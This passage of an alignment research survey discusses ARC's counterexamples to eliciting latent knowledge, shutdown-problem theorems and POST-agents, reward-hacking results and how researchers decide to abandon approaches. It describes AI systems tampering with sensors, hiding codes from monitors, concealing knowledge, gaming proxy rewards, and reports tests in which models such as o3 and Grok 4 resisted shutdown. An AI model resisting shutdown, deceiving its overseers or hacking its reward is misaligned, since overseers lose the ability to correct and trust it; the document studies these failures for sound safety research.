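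The problem arises when the predictor finds a new way to predict. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor could track each cell of the grid or track "gliders", which are patterns that move across it. Even if gliders contribute only 1% of the prediction at first, the translator needs a whole new section to translate them. If that section takes 20,000 lines and a simulator takes 5,000, training will add the simulator. The reporter then gives true answers about whatever the predictor represents as cells and outputs what people would believe about the rest.

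The predictor might go through intermediate stages, or learn to convert gliders into cells to make its own predictions, and the reporter could reuse that conversion. ARC's harder counterexample is a predictor that improves its predictions more by refining its new method than by learning to convert between gliders and cells.

### What the families have in common

All these schemes need a property that the translator has and the simulator lacks. A breaker can look for a world in which the simulator can easily acquire the property, or one in which the translator doesn't have it. Random seeds and coded messages are examples of the first case, while continuity and reading a fixed set of activations fail in the second.

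When the simulator can acquire the property, the arithmetic is simple. If S is the cost of the simulator, T the cost of the translator and c the cost of whatever trick satisfies the new training objective, training prefers the modified simulator when

S + c < T

In ARC's worlds, T grows with the size of the predictor while S stays the same. With S at 5,000 lines and T at 200,000, the designers could force the simulator to learn 50 tricks of 1,000 lines each, and it would still be much the shorter program. The same inequality defeats several other families in the contest:

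| What the scheme rewards | What a modified simulator does |
|---|---|
| Reporters that can't easily be turned into predictors of human behavior | Scrambles its own code so that nothing else can reuse it |
| Right answers when part of the video is missing | Guesses at the missing part, then simulates the person |
| Agreement with other reporters | Agrees, because the others are mostly simulators too |
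| Plausible answers after someone edits the predictor's state | Treats the edit as a coded message and answers as a person would who believed it |

A patch could defeat the whole family by making c grow with T. ARC thought that checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations might do this, because a cheating reporter would have to consider an enormous number of situations it might be compared on. ARC also argued that this could fail, but called its argument "very far from watertight".

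### Widening a counterexample

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) breaker starts with the general idea behind a proposal and tries to defeat every version of it at once. The procedure has roughly four steps. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, an ARC post by Christiano, illustrates them with one case, proposals to use extra sensors to catch tampering.

1. **Remove the details.** Developers install additional cameras, microphones or seismographs, don't ask the AI to predict their readings, and show the readings to the people who label the data. It doesn't matter which instruments they use or how many.
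2. **Name the property that every version needs.** The simulator must be unable to anticipate what those people will see.
3. **Describe a world without that property.** The AI notices the sensors, or guesses from the developers' past behavior where they are. It predicts those readings too, and then what a person would conclude from all of them.
4. **Check whether a patch forces a new assumption.** If the same world defeats the patched scheme, the scheme still belongs to the family.

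One patch is to choose the sensors at random and train the AI to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it. People could then look at predicted readings from many sensors that nobody installed. But in training, the AI predicts readings only from sensors that exist. If it can tell that nobody installed the sensor described, it may take the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, instead of working out what the sensor would have shown. The same counterexample therefore threatens the patched scheme, which still belongs to the family.

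Christiano also described a world in which the AI has secretly built tiny machines that replace everything in the room with convincing fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound and make a yolk, so no sensor would reveal the tampering. This counterexample assumes much more than one in which the AI notices a microphone, and a breaker would need it only if the builder found a way to get sensible predictions for sensors that don't exist.

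Developers could also test a finished vault by asking how many steps the AI would need to make something look wrong. They would hope that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. But suppose that when an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering, the resulting fake takes N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, the fake takes ten steps to expose. After 2,100 steps, it takes 200, more than the roughly 110 needed to tamper with an untouched vault, so the vault with the most tampering looks the safest.

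If a removed detail helped the scheme work, the breaker has defeated only a weaker version of the scheme. The judges checked for this, which benefited contestants whose proposals had several ingredients.

### Are these counterexamples fair?

A world with all the features on ARC's list is odd. ARC also assumed, for simplicity, that the predictor stores its knowledge as a neat network of causes and effects, though no trained model is that tidy. ARC replied that it would be strange for a method to work on messy predictors and fail on neat ones. It had also found similar counterexamples for other simple kinds of predictor. Christiano claimed only that the failures were possible. He thought it would also be interesting to look for the most probable ones and estimate their probability, but he wasn't doing that. Even with the tiny machines, he left it to the builder to show that they couldn't exist.

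That is enough to reject a scheme under the worst-case standard, but it is weak evidence about any particular AI. The inequality depends on T being far larger than S. ARC conceded that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the translator in its example couldn't keep getting longer forever. It also thought a clever choice of training questions might make simulation slow. In a real system, c might exceed the difference between T and S after a few patches. Measuring how fast T and S grow would help show whether a family is hopeless in practice.

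A different complaint about fairness came up when a contestant asked about training many reporters and picking out the honest one by hand. The reply was that this would work if a person could tell which one was honest, but the breaker can say that the person thinks of nothing clever and falls back on one of the existing proposals, which all have counterexamples. The contestant suggested giving the reporters strange inputs and looking for a small group that behaved differently, since translators should be rare. That fails because there are exponentially many ways to modify a simulator so that it behaves differently on strange inputs, so nearly all the unusual reporters would be simulators.

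It is fair to assume that people will be stupid here, because the proposal left its hardest step to a person without explaining how to do it. In its rules, ARC sensibly assumes that the people questioning the reporter can't think of questions that a simulator would find hard, but it doesn't assume this about the contestant, who is free to invent a trick and write it into the scheme. The counterexample defeats a scheme with a missing step, but it isn't evidence that the step is impossible.

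### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now test parts of ARC's story on language models, including the assumption that training may find something easier to learn than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. They picked one solution in each pair at random and added a statement that a character agreed with it. Most methods for eliciting the model's own judgment lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed the results by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, most methods sorted political statements by party leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

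Some of these methods used no labels, and others trained on easy questions in the hope that honesty would carry over to hard ones, as in ARC's original strategy. Combining many predictors helped in some tests but not reliably. ARC had predicted this for reporters that have to agree, since agreement helps only if some are already honest.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately impossible task in which the better of two poems is, by definition, the one that mentions the sun. The method couldn't discover this rule because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. If elicitation works only for concepts that are prominent in the model, it should do better on arithmetic than on facts that people have no words for.

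One family of schemes from the contest trains a model with a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it can then answer as a perfect evaluator would want. ARC's counterexample is a model that learns to imitate each evaluator and behaves strangely when told to expect one that never appeared in training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) later tested this family on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They had a model check one-digit sums, rewarded it to varying degrees for accepting wrong answers, and labelled each training example with the evaluator's suggestibility. In use, they set the label to 0%, lower than any in training.

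The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% when it trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, and the method worked in only six of them. The experiment is encouraging about extrapolating to a stricter evaluator, but any strict evaluator can check a one-digit sum, and ARC was worried about cases in which even the most careful evaluator is wrong.

A method from Anthropic comes closest to rewarding answers that are useful to another AI. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, much as in the steganography counterexample. The researchers prevented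 this by first training both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude. Afterward, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a hidden code. They still think enough further training would probably produce one.

A description can be useful and false even without a code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training with a small model but started from summaries that Claude had been asked to make false. At the end, 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were implausible, yet the reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% after normal training. This may be because the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that was most of what the second model needed. Normal training wasn't much better for accuracy, since the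 share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while the reconstructions improved. Anthropic's larger models did better, especially on general themes.

The descriptions contain information about what a model represents. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on models that had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named different words for different models even when the models read identical text, so they can't have come from the text alone. In Anthropic's own test, AI agents investigating a model with a hidden motive identified the motive more often when they could read such descriptions. An unreliable reporter is much more useful when an investigator can check its surprising claims in other ways than when it is the only safeguard.

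Simpler methods can also reveal secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote its replies as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the first few words of a reply and letting the model continue. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers had tested this and other recent techniques on models not built to resist them. The secrets were also easy to put into words, unlike the physics behind the tampering in ARC's hardest cases.

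## Impossibility theorems and the shutdown problem

ARC's judges had to decide for each proposal whether a known counterexample also defeated it. An impossibility theorem makes that decision easier because it shows that every scheme meeting certain premises fails, including schemes nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who wants to patch a failed scheme then has to say which premise the new version gives up, so that the theorem no longer applies. This differs from lemma-incorporation, in which a mathematician adds a condition to make a theorem hold.

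Looking for such a proof can also waste time, because the task may be possible. A commenter on *My research methodology* quoted advice from Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility results about networks of computers. Lynch and her colleagues often worked on an impossibility proof until they got stuck, then tried to find an algorithm until they got stuck again. Christiano replied that if he ever had an algorithm with no failure story, he would start looking for a reason why no such story could exist.

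In alignment, the problem of switching off an AI that would rather keep working has attracted several such theorems.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. They thought that failing to make agents corrigible would be reason enough to give up on a project, approach or methodology. To study the problem in miniature, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, W, scores its normal work, and another, S, rewards it for shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

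1. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes W.

The simplest idea is to use W as long as nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 5 points' worth of work, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected scores are:

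| Reward for shutting down | Leaves button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 86.5 | 18.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 10, with utility indifference | 100 | 95 | 95 |

With a reward of 10, the agent makes sacrifices to prevent the button from being pressed. With a reward of 200, it makes sacrifices to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed.

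Utility indifference, the method in the last row, keeps the two sides equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with an AI whose guard keeps a finger on a detonator. Such an AI would normally try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied,

U = W if nobody presses the button

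U = S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[W | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. The adjustment f adds what the agent would have expected from continuing to work and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. If the agent in the table leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so a press is worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as no press.

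This agent shuts down after a press, and it won't give up a fraction of a point just to change the chance of a press. But the method fails the fourth requirement entirely. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. A feature that stops the machines after a press takes time to write, so the work is worth 99 points with the feature and 100 without it. Shutting down is worth 10 points if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. After a press, the agent gets 10 + (99 − 10) = 99 points with the feature and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 without it. The adjustment compensates the agent for the damage, so the agent leaves the feature out.

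The second and third requirements also fail in some cases. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5 points. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[W | no press] is 10, and the adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads.

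Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but the construction problem looked harder. Until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes W and is sure that nobody will ever press it. Such an agent wouldn't give up any W for a shutdown feature. If "otherwise" in the fifth requirement covers every moment before a press, then no agent can meet both the fourth and fifth requirements when the feature reduces W at all. Designers have to decide how much work the agent should give up to keep its machines under control.

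Designers can also give up the third requirement on purpose. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to shut down, and which does useful work as a means to that end. If it escapes human control, it should switch itself off instead of harming anyone. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

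### Thornley's three theorems

The results in *Corrigibility* apply to agents that maximize expected utility. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

In the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley proved that if the agent prefers what will happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what will happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof needs six premises:

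| Premise | What it means | What giving it up would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Utility indifference, with the problems above |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes that into account now | An agent that can't think one step ahead |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself | Training a strong and general aversion to tampering |
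| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to it | No obvious benefit for shutdown |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | No obvious benefit for shutdown |
| Better chances | It wants outcomes it prefers to be more likely | An agent that doesn't act sensibly under uncertainty |

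Backward induction lets the agent treat each action as a gamble between the shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed. The agent wants better chances of the outcome it prefers, so it chooses the action that makes that outcome most likely.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem limits how often an agent can lack such a preference. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

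In Thornley's example, an agent has either a short life or a long one, and discovers from zero to five facts in it. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It prefers a short life with four facts to one with three, so it also prefers the short life with four to the long life with two. By the same reasoning, for each short life there is at most one long life that the agent values equally. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life, and has a preference about shutdown in at least 30.

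Tampering with a button usually takes time and energy, which might discourage an agent with only a weak preference. The third theorem shows that the time and energy required aren't a reliable deterrent on their own. It keeps the second theorem's premises and adds that the agent is at least slightly patient and cares only about its score at each step and when the button is pressed.

Let (5, 5) stand for five facts at each of two steps, and (5, off) for five facts at the first step followed by shutdown. An agent that would give up one fact now for three more later prefers (4, 8) to (5, 5) and (5, 5) to (6, 2). If it prefers (5, 5) to (5, off), it also prefers (4, 8) to (5, off), so it will give up a fact now to avoid shutdown. If it prefers (5, off) to (5, 5), it also prefers (5, off) to (6, 2), so it will give up a fact now to be shut down. If it is indifferent between (5, 5) and (5, off),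 both results follow. More patient agents will give up more facts now to cause or prevent shutdown, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

For each premise, Thornley asked whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would make the agent safe to shut down. At first glance, no premise got a clear yes to both questions.

### Giving up completeness

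In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. Designers would train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers a long life with ten paperclips to an equally long one with nine, but has no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips either contains. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

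People sometimes have preferences like this. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the mint with chips over plain mint. No single score for each flavor can represent these choices, since pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint. POST avoids the second theorem because, as in this example, improving one option doesn't turn a lack of preference into a preference.

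Thornley doesn't want a capable agent to decide at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, the agent would choose between gambles that each leave some chance of shutdown at every possible time. Thornley expects a competent agent not to give anything up just to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. Similarly, someone who likes all the flavors on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the owner to favor one. Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality.

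Suppose a POST-agent can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it shuts down early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if it shuts down late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer would resist shutdown. A POST-agent would end up with one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting it, whether shutdown comes early or late. Resisting would only make late shutdown more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it allows shutdown even though its designers failed to give it good goals.

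Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. For these, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, from further conditions. The agent adds up each option's expected value for every possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is, and picks the option with the highest total. If spending a user's money now yields $1 whenever shutdown comes, and investing it yields nothing before an early shutdown and $3 before a late one, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for spending and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing. The agent invests, so it can still make long-term plans.

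The same rule can still favor resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent thinks surviving an attempt to shut it down would show that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer token resistance that barely improves its chances of survival. Thornley also expects the agent to be less sure about whether people will let it continue than about its own power, which favors allowing shutdown. Both replies depend on the agent's beliefs, so designers would have to check those as well as its preferences.

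*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favors incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI assistant tries to satisfy human preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward for training POST-agents and tried it on simple ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then used it to train more advanced agents. These agents collect coins in a small grid, and can press a button that delays their shutdown. An agent plays the same grid several times, and on run i its reward is

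λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9, two lengths are available, and the first two runs were short. A third short run multiplies the reward by 0.9, while a long one multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as possible.

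On grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained this way chose between the lengths fairly evenly. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents did, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness reduced overfitting.

An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes tests on two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average probability Qwen gave the longer option fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% after. The harder test checked whether the models would act to delay shutdown when doing so raised their overall expected score but lowered their score for every given length, as in the paperclip example.

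| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Training never included choices like these, so the results support Thornley's prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score at every trajectory length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule against interfering with shutdown.

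### Objections from 2026

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's first theorem doesn't show that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. The theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down, and the request may give it reasons to comply. Similarly, a dog with something disgusting in its mouth wants to eat it, but may drop it when told to. If people tell the agent that they fear a catastrophe, it learns something about the likely consequences of continuing. If it cares about people's wishes, it may also dislike ignoring them, which would violate the theorem's premise that the agent doesn't care about tampering.

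Thornley introduced the theorem by pointing out how hard it is to make an AI do everything people want. Thorstad replies that an AI can fall well short of that and still respond to an urgent warning. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it is less helpful to a designer who wants a safeguard in case an AI does not care about such warnings.

Thorstad also examines a test of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave the models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to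 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. That suggests the models were mostly trying to finish an assignment under unclear instructions. Their resistance is weak evidence of a lasting preference to stay on, which is what the theorems concern.

Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 1,000. An agent that wants coins always takes the long run, but a perfectly trained POST-agent takes it only half the time and averages about 500 coins. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with others of the same length. They chose this measure because an agent that reliably took the long run would have a preference about shutdown. Their 11% and 18% improvements therefore don't resolve Thorstad's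 objection. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

### A new scheme within an old approach

Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization altogether. Thornley's proposal partly does this, since a POST-agent has no single utility function covering lives of every length. The proposal keeps their idea that designers should remove the incentive to resist shutdown instead of countering it with penalties, which they compared to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. In that sense, POST is a new scheme within the same approach.

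POST is a better response to a counterexample than another penalty. It gives up a premise that the second and third theorems need, and it led to a prediction that the tests partly confirmed. But the fourth requirement, which utility indifference missed, is still a problem. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build subagents that resist shutdown. The reply gave two plausible reasons for optimism that aren't part of the proof: exact copies of a POST-agent would also have POST preferences, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to build subagents secretly, so people would probably notice them.

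### Proxy rewards that nobody can hack

Another impossibility theorem concerns something developers do constantly, which is to train an AI on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

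A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J is its expected total reward. If the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, some change of policy increases J under the proxy but decreases it under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, if and only if the two functions rank every policy in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same score.

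Suppose a cleaning robot can take two actions, dusting with probability p and mopping with probability q. Its designers value both equally, so the true score is p + q, but the proxy rewards only dusting, so the proxy score is p. If the robot never chooses at random, it has four policies:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |
| Mop only | 0 | 1 |
| Dust only | 1 | 1 |
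| Do both | 1 | 2 |

No switch between these four raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, so the pair is unhackable here. It becomes hackable if random policies are allowed. For example, a robot that dusts 40% of the time and always mops has a proxy score of 0.4 and a true score of 1.4. If it switches to dusting 50% of the time and never mopping, its proxy score rises to 0.5 and its true score falls to 0.5.

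The reason is that each score changes at a constant rate as p or q changes, so it has one direction in which it increases fastest. Unless both scores share that direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Excluding bad policies doesn't prevent this if the remaining policies can still vary slightly in every direction. For example, a robot required to dust at least 90% of the time could still go from 94% dusting and 90% mopping to 95% dusting and 10% mopping.

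A developer who keeps correcting a proxy reward can't make it unhackable over all policies until it ranks every one of them correctly. The alternative is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. If one of them scores higher on the repaired reward, it isn't worse on the true reward. That is enough to decide whether to replace the reference policy, but it doesn't make the repaired reward safe for comparing other policies.

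### Ruling out a method without settling the question

Computer science has a precedent for a theorem that rules out a whole method without ruling out its goal. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied what happens when programs can consult an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in one step. Many proof methods relativize, meaning their proofs still work if every program can consult the same oracle.

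There is an oracle so powerful that finding a solution becomes as easy as checking one. A second oracle may contain one secret string among the 2ⁿ strings of length n. A program can check a suggested string with one question, but to find out whether a secret string exists, it may have to try almost every possibility, which is more than 10³⁰ if n is 100. A relativizing proof must work with any oracle, but P and NP are equal with the first oracle and differ with the second, so no relativizing proof can settle whether they are equal.

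P versus NP was still open 50 years later, but researchers got past this kind of barrier on another problem. Around 1990, they proved that a judge with limited computing power can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already found an oracle for which even a weaker version of this claim is false. The proof worked because it used the internal structure of computations, which an oracle hides.

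Li and colleagues' limit on AI debate is similar in that it covers only protocols that treat human judgment as a black box. Thornley's second and third theorems likewise rule out one way of building agents that people can shut down, but leave open whether agents with incomplete preferences would work.

### Unrealistic premises and rare cases

A valid proof reveals little about real systems if its premises don't fit them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers a trained agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. In Thorstad's reconstruction, the paper assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a function favors shutdown, swapping the values it assigns to shutdown and to a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function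 that fits the training equally well but opposes shutdown. With nine such states, at most one function in ten favors shutdown.

Thorstad objects that training does constrain what an agent does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. Experiments in which good behavior spread beyond its training examples support this, though KataGo's trouble with new rings of stones is a reason not to rely on such generalization in unfamiliar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues' theorems about power, arguing that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

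Thornley's definition of preference also fits language models poorly. A model that samples its answers gives every option some probability, so strictly speaking it has no preferences. If developers make the model always give its most likely answer, a POST-agent would lose the randomness that its training was meant to produce. Researchers can measure how close a model comes to Neutrality, but the theorem describes agents that satisfy it exactly, so it doesn't establish how safe a model is if it gives something up to delay shutdown 23% of the time.

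Even when the premises hold, a theorem may establish only that a bad case exists. Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes make sacrifices to influence shutdown, but not how often it will face such a choice. The unhackability theorem doesn't measure how much damage a hack does. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 point for dusting and 0.99 for mopping, while the designers value both at 1. The pair is hackable, because shifting a little effort from mopping to dusting can raise the proxy and lower the true score. But raising the proxy can never lower the true score by more than 0.01 points, and a robot that maximizes the proxy does both jobs every time, as its designers want.

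## How researchers decide to continue or stop

Researchers still have to decide whether to keep working on an approach after a theorem rules out a scheme based on it or a counterexample shows that the scheme fails. Rohin Shah's question to Christiano about when a failure story is compelling enough to switch algorithms was partly about this decision.

Around 2016, people objected that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if each human helper knew only one of them, or to reproduce a flash of insight. In 2020, Christiano wrote about information that an AI has but can't explain piece by piece. Shah thought this was mostly the old objection in a clearer and more general form, so he asked what had changed.

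Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. By that standard, amplification had probably always had a plausible failure story, except perhaps briefly while he was writing one early post. He had, however, changed his guess about how much a working algorithm would resemble amplification.

He gave several reasons why he had stayed optimistic until mid-2017. When he first discussed the translation problem, he thought learning the language might itself happen inside amplification, with the helpers dividing up the work. This left a large problem open, but it didn't look like a refutation. Then he moved to applied work for a while, and his views changed more slowly. He also had only a vague idea of what an AI would have to do to be safe in the worst case, and had to work through many examples to get a clearer one. He wrote that some flaws should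 have been obvious in advance, but that too many parts of the scheme might have been broken for him to give each one the attention it deserved.

Part of his optimism came from not having looked recently. He was mostly busy with something else, though outsiders may assume that a capable researcher who stays with an approach for years keeps weighing the objections and finding them weak.

### Plans that avoid the central difficulty

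Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a different test in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He asked which problem a plan would solve if it worked. In his view, the central difficulty is that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to many new domains, but its good behavior won't carry over nearly as well. He went through about a dozen plans and argued that most of them did not address this difficulty. If he was right, even good patches to those plans were a waste of time.

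One plan, Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, addresses how an AI should extend a concept beyond its training data. Soares understood it as a way for an AI to notice that its data is ambiguous and ask people for more labels. Armstrong replied that asking for labels was a minor part of the method that he had repeatedly tried to play down. He said the main aim was to have the AI generate several possible extensions of its goal, including some that humanity would survive, and then select one of those.

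That reply corrects the description, but two hard steps remain. The list has to contain a survivable goal, and the selection has to find it. Soares could reasonably say that the central difficulty now lies in those steps. His test also depends on whether he is right about what the central difficulty is. A researcher who expects abilities to spread gradually, with time to correct the AI along the way, has much less reason to abandon the plans Soares criticized.

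### Why some people should stay

Even if everyone agrees that one approach is the most promising, it may be a mistake for everyone to work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point with a simple model in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In the model, a community has more than one method for solving a problem, and each extra person improves a method's chances by less than the person before.

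Suppose there are ten researchers and two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B has a 30% chance, independently of A. If an approach is workable, each person on it has a 30% chance of making it succeed. With n people on A and 10 − n on B,

chance that A succeeds = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

chance that B succeeds = 0.3 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
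|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% | 0% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 57% | 15% | 63.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 55% | 20% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 25% | 62.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 29% | 29.2% |

The best division of the ten people puts three on B, the approach all ten consider less likely to work, because the first person on B adds nine percentage points to its chances, while the tenth person on A adds less than one.

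Kitcher also noticed that ambition can help divide researchers between approaches. If everyone picks the approach most likely to be right, all ten choose A. But suppose the people on a successful approach share the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect about 6% of the credit, and the first to switch to B can expect 9%. People gain by switching until eight are on A and two are on B, which is close to the best division.

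Suppose seven people in the field are working on A when somebody finds a counterexample that cuts the chance that A is workable from 60% to 30%. The two approaches are then equally promising and the best division is five and five, so two of the seven should leave A. All seven should leave only if a counterexample rules out every version of A, which would reduce its chance to zero.

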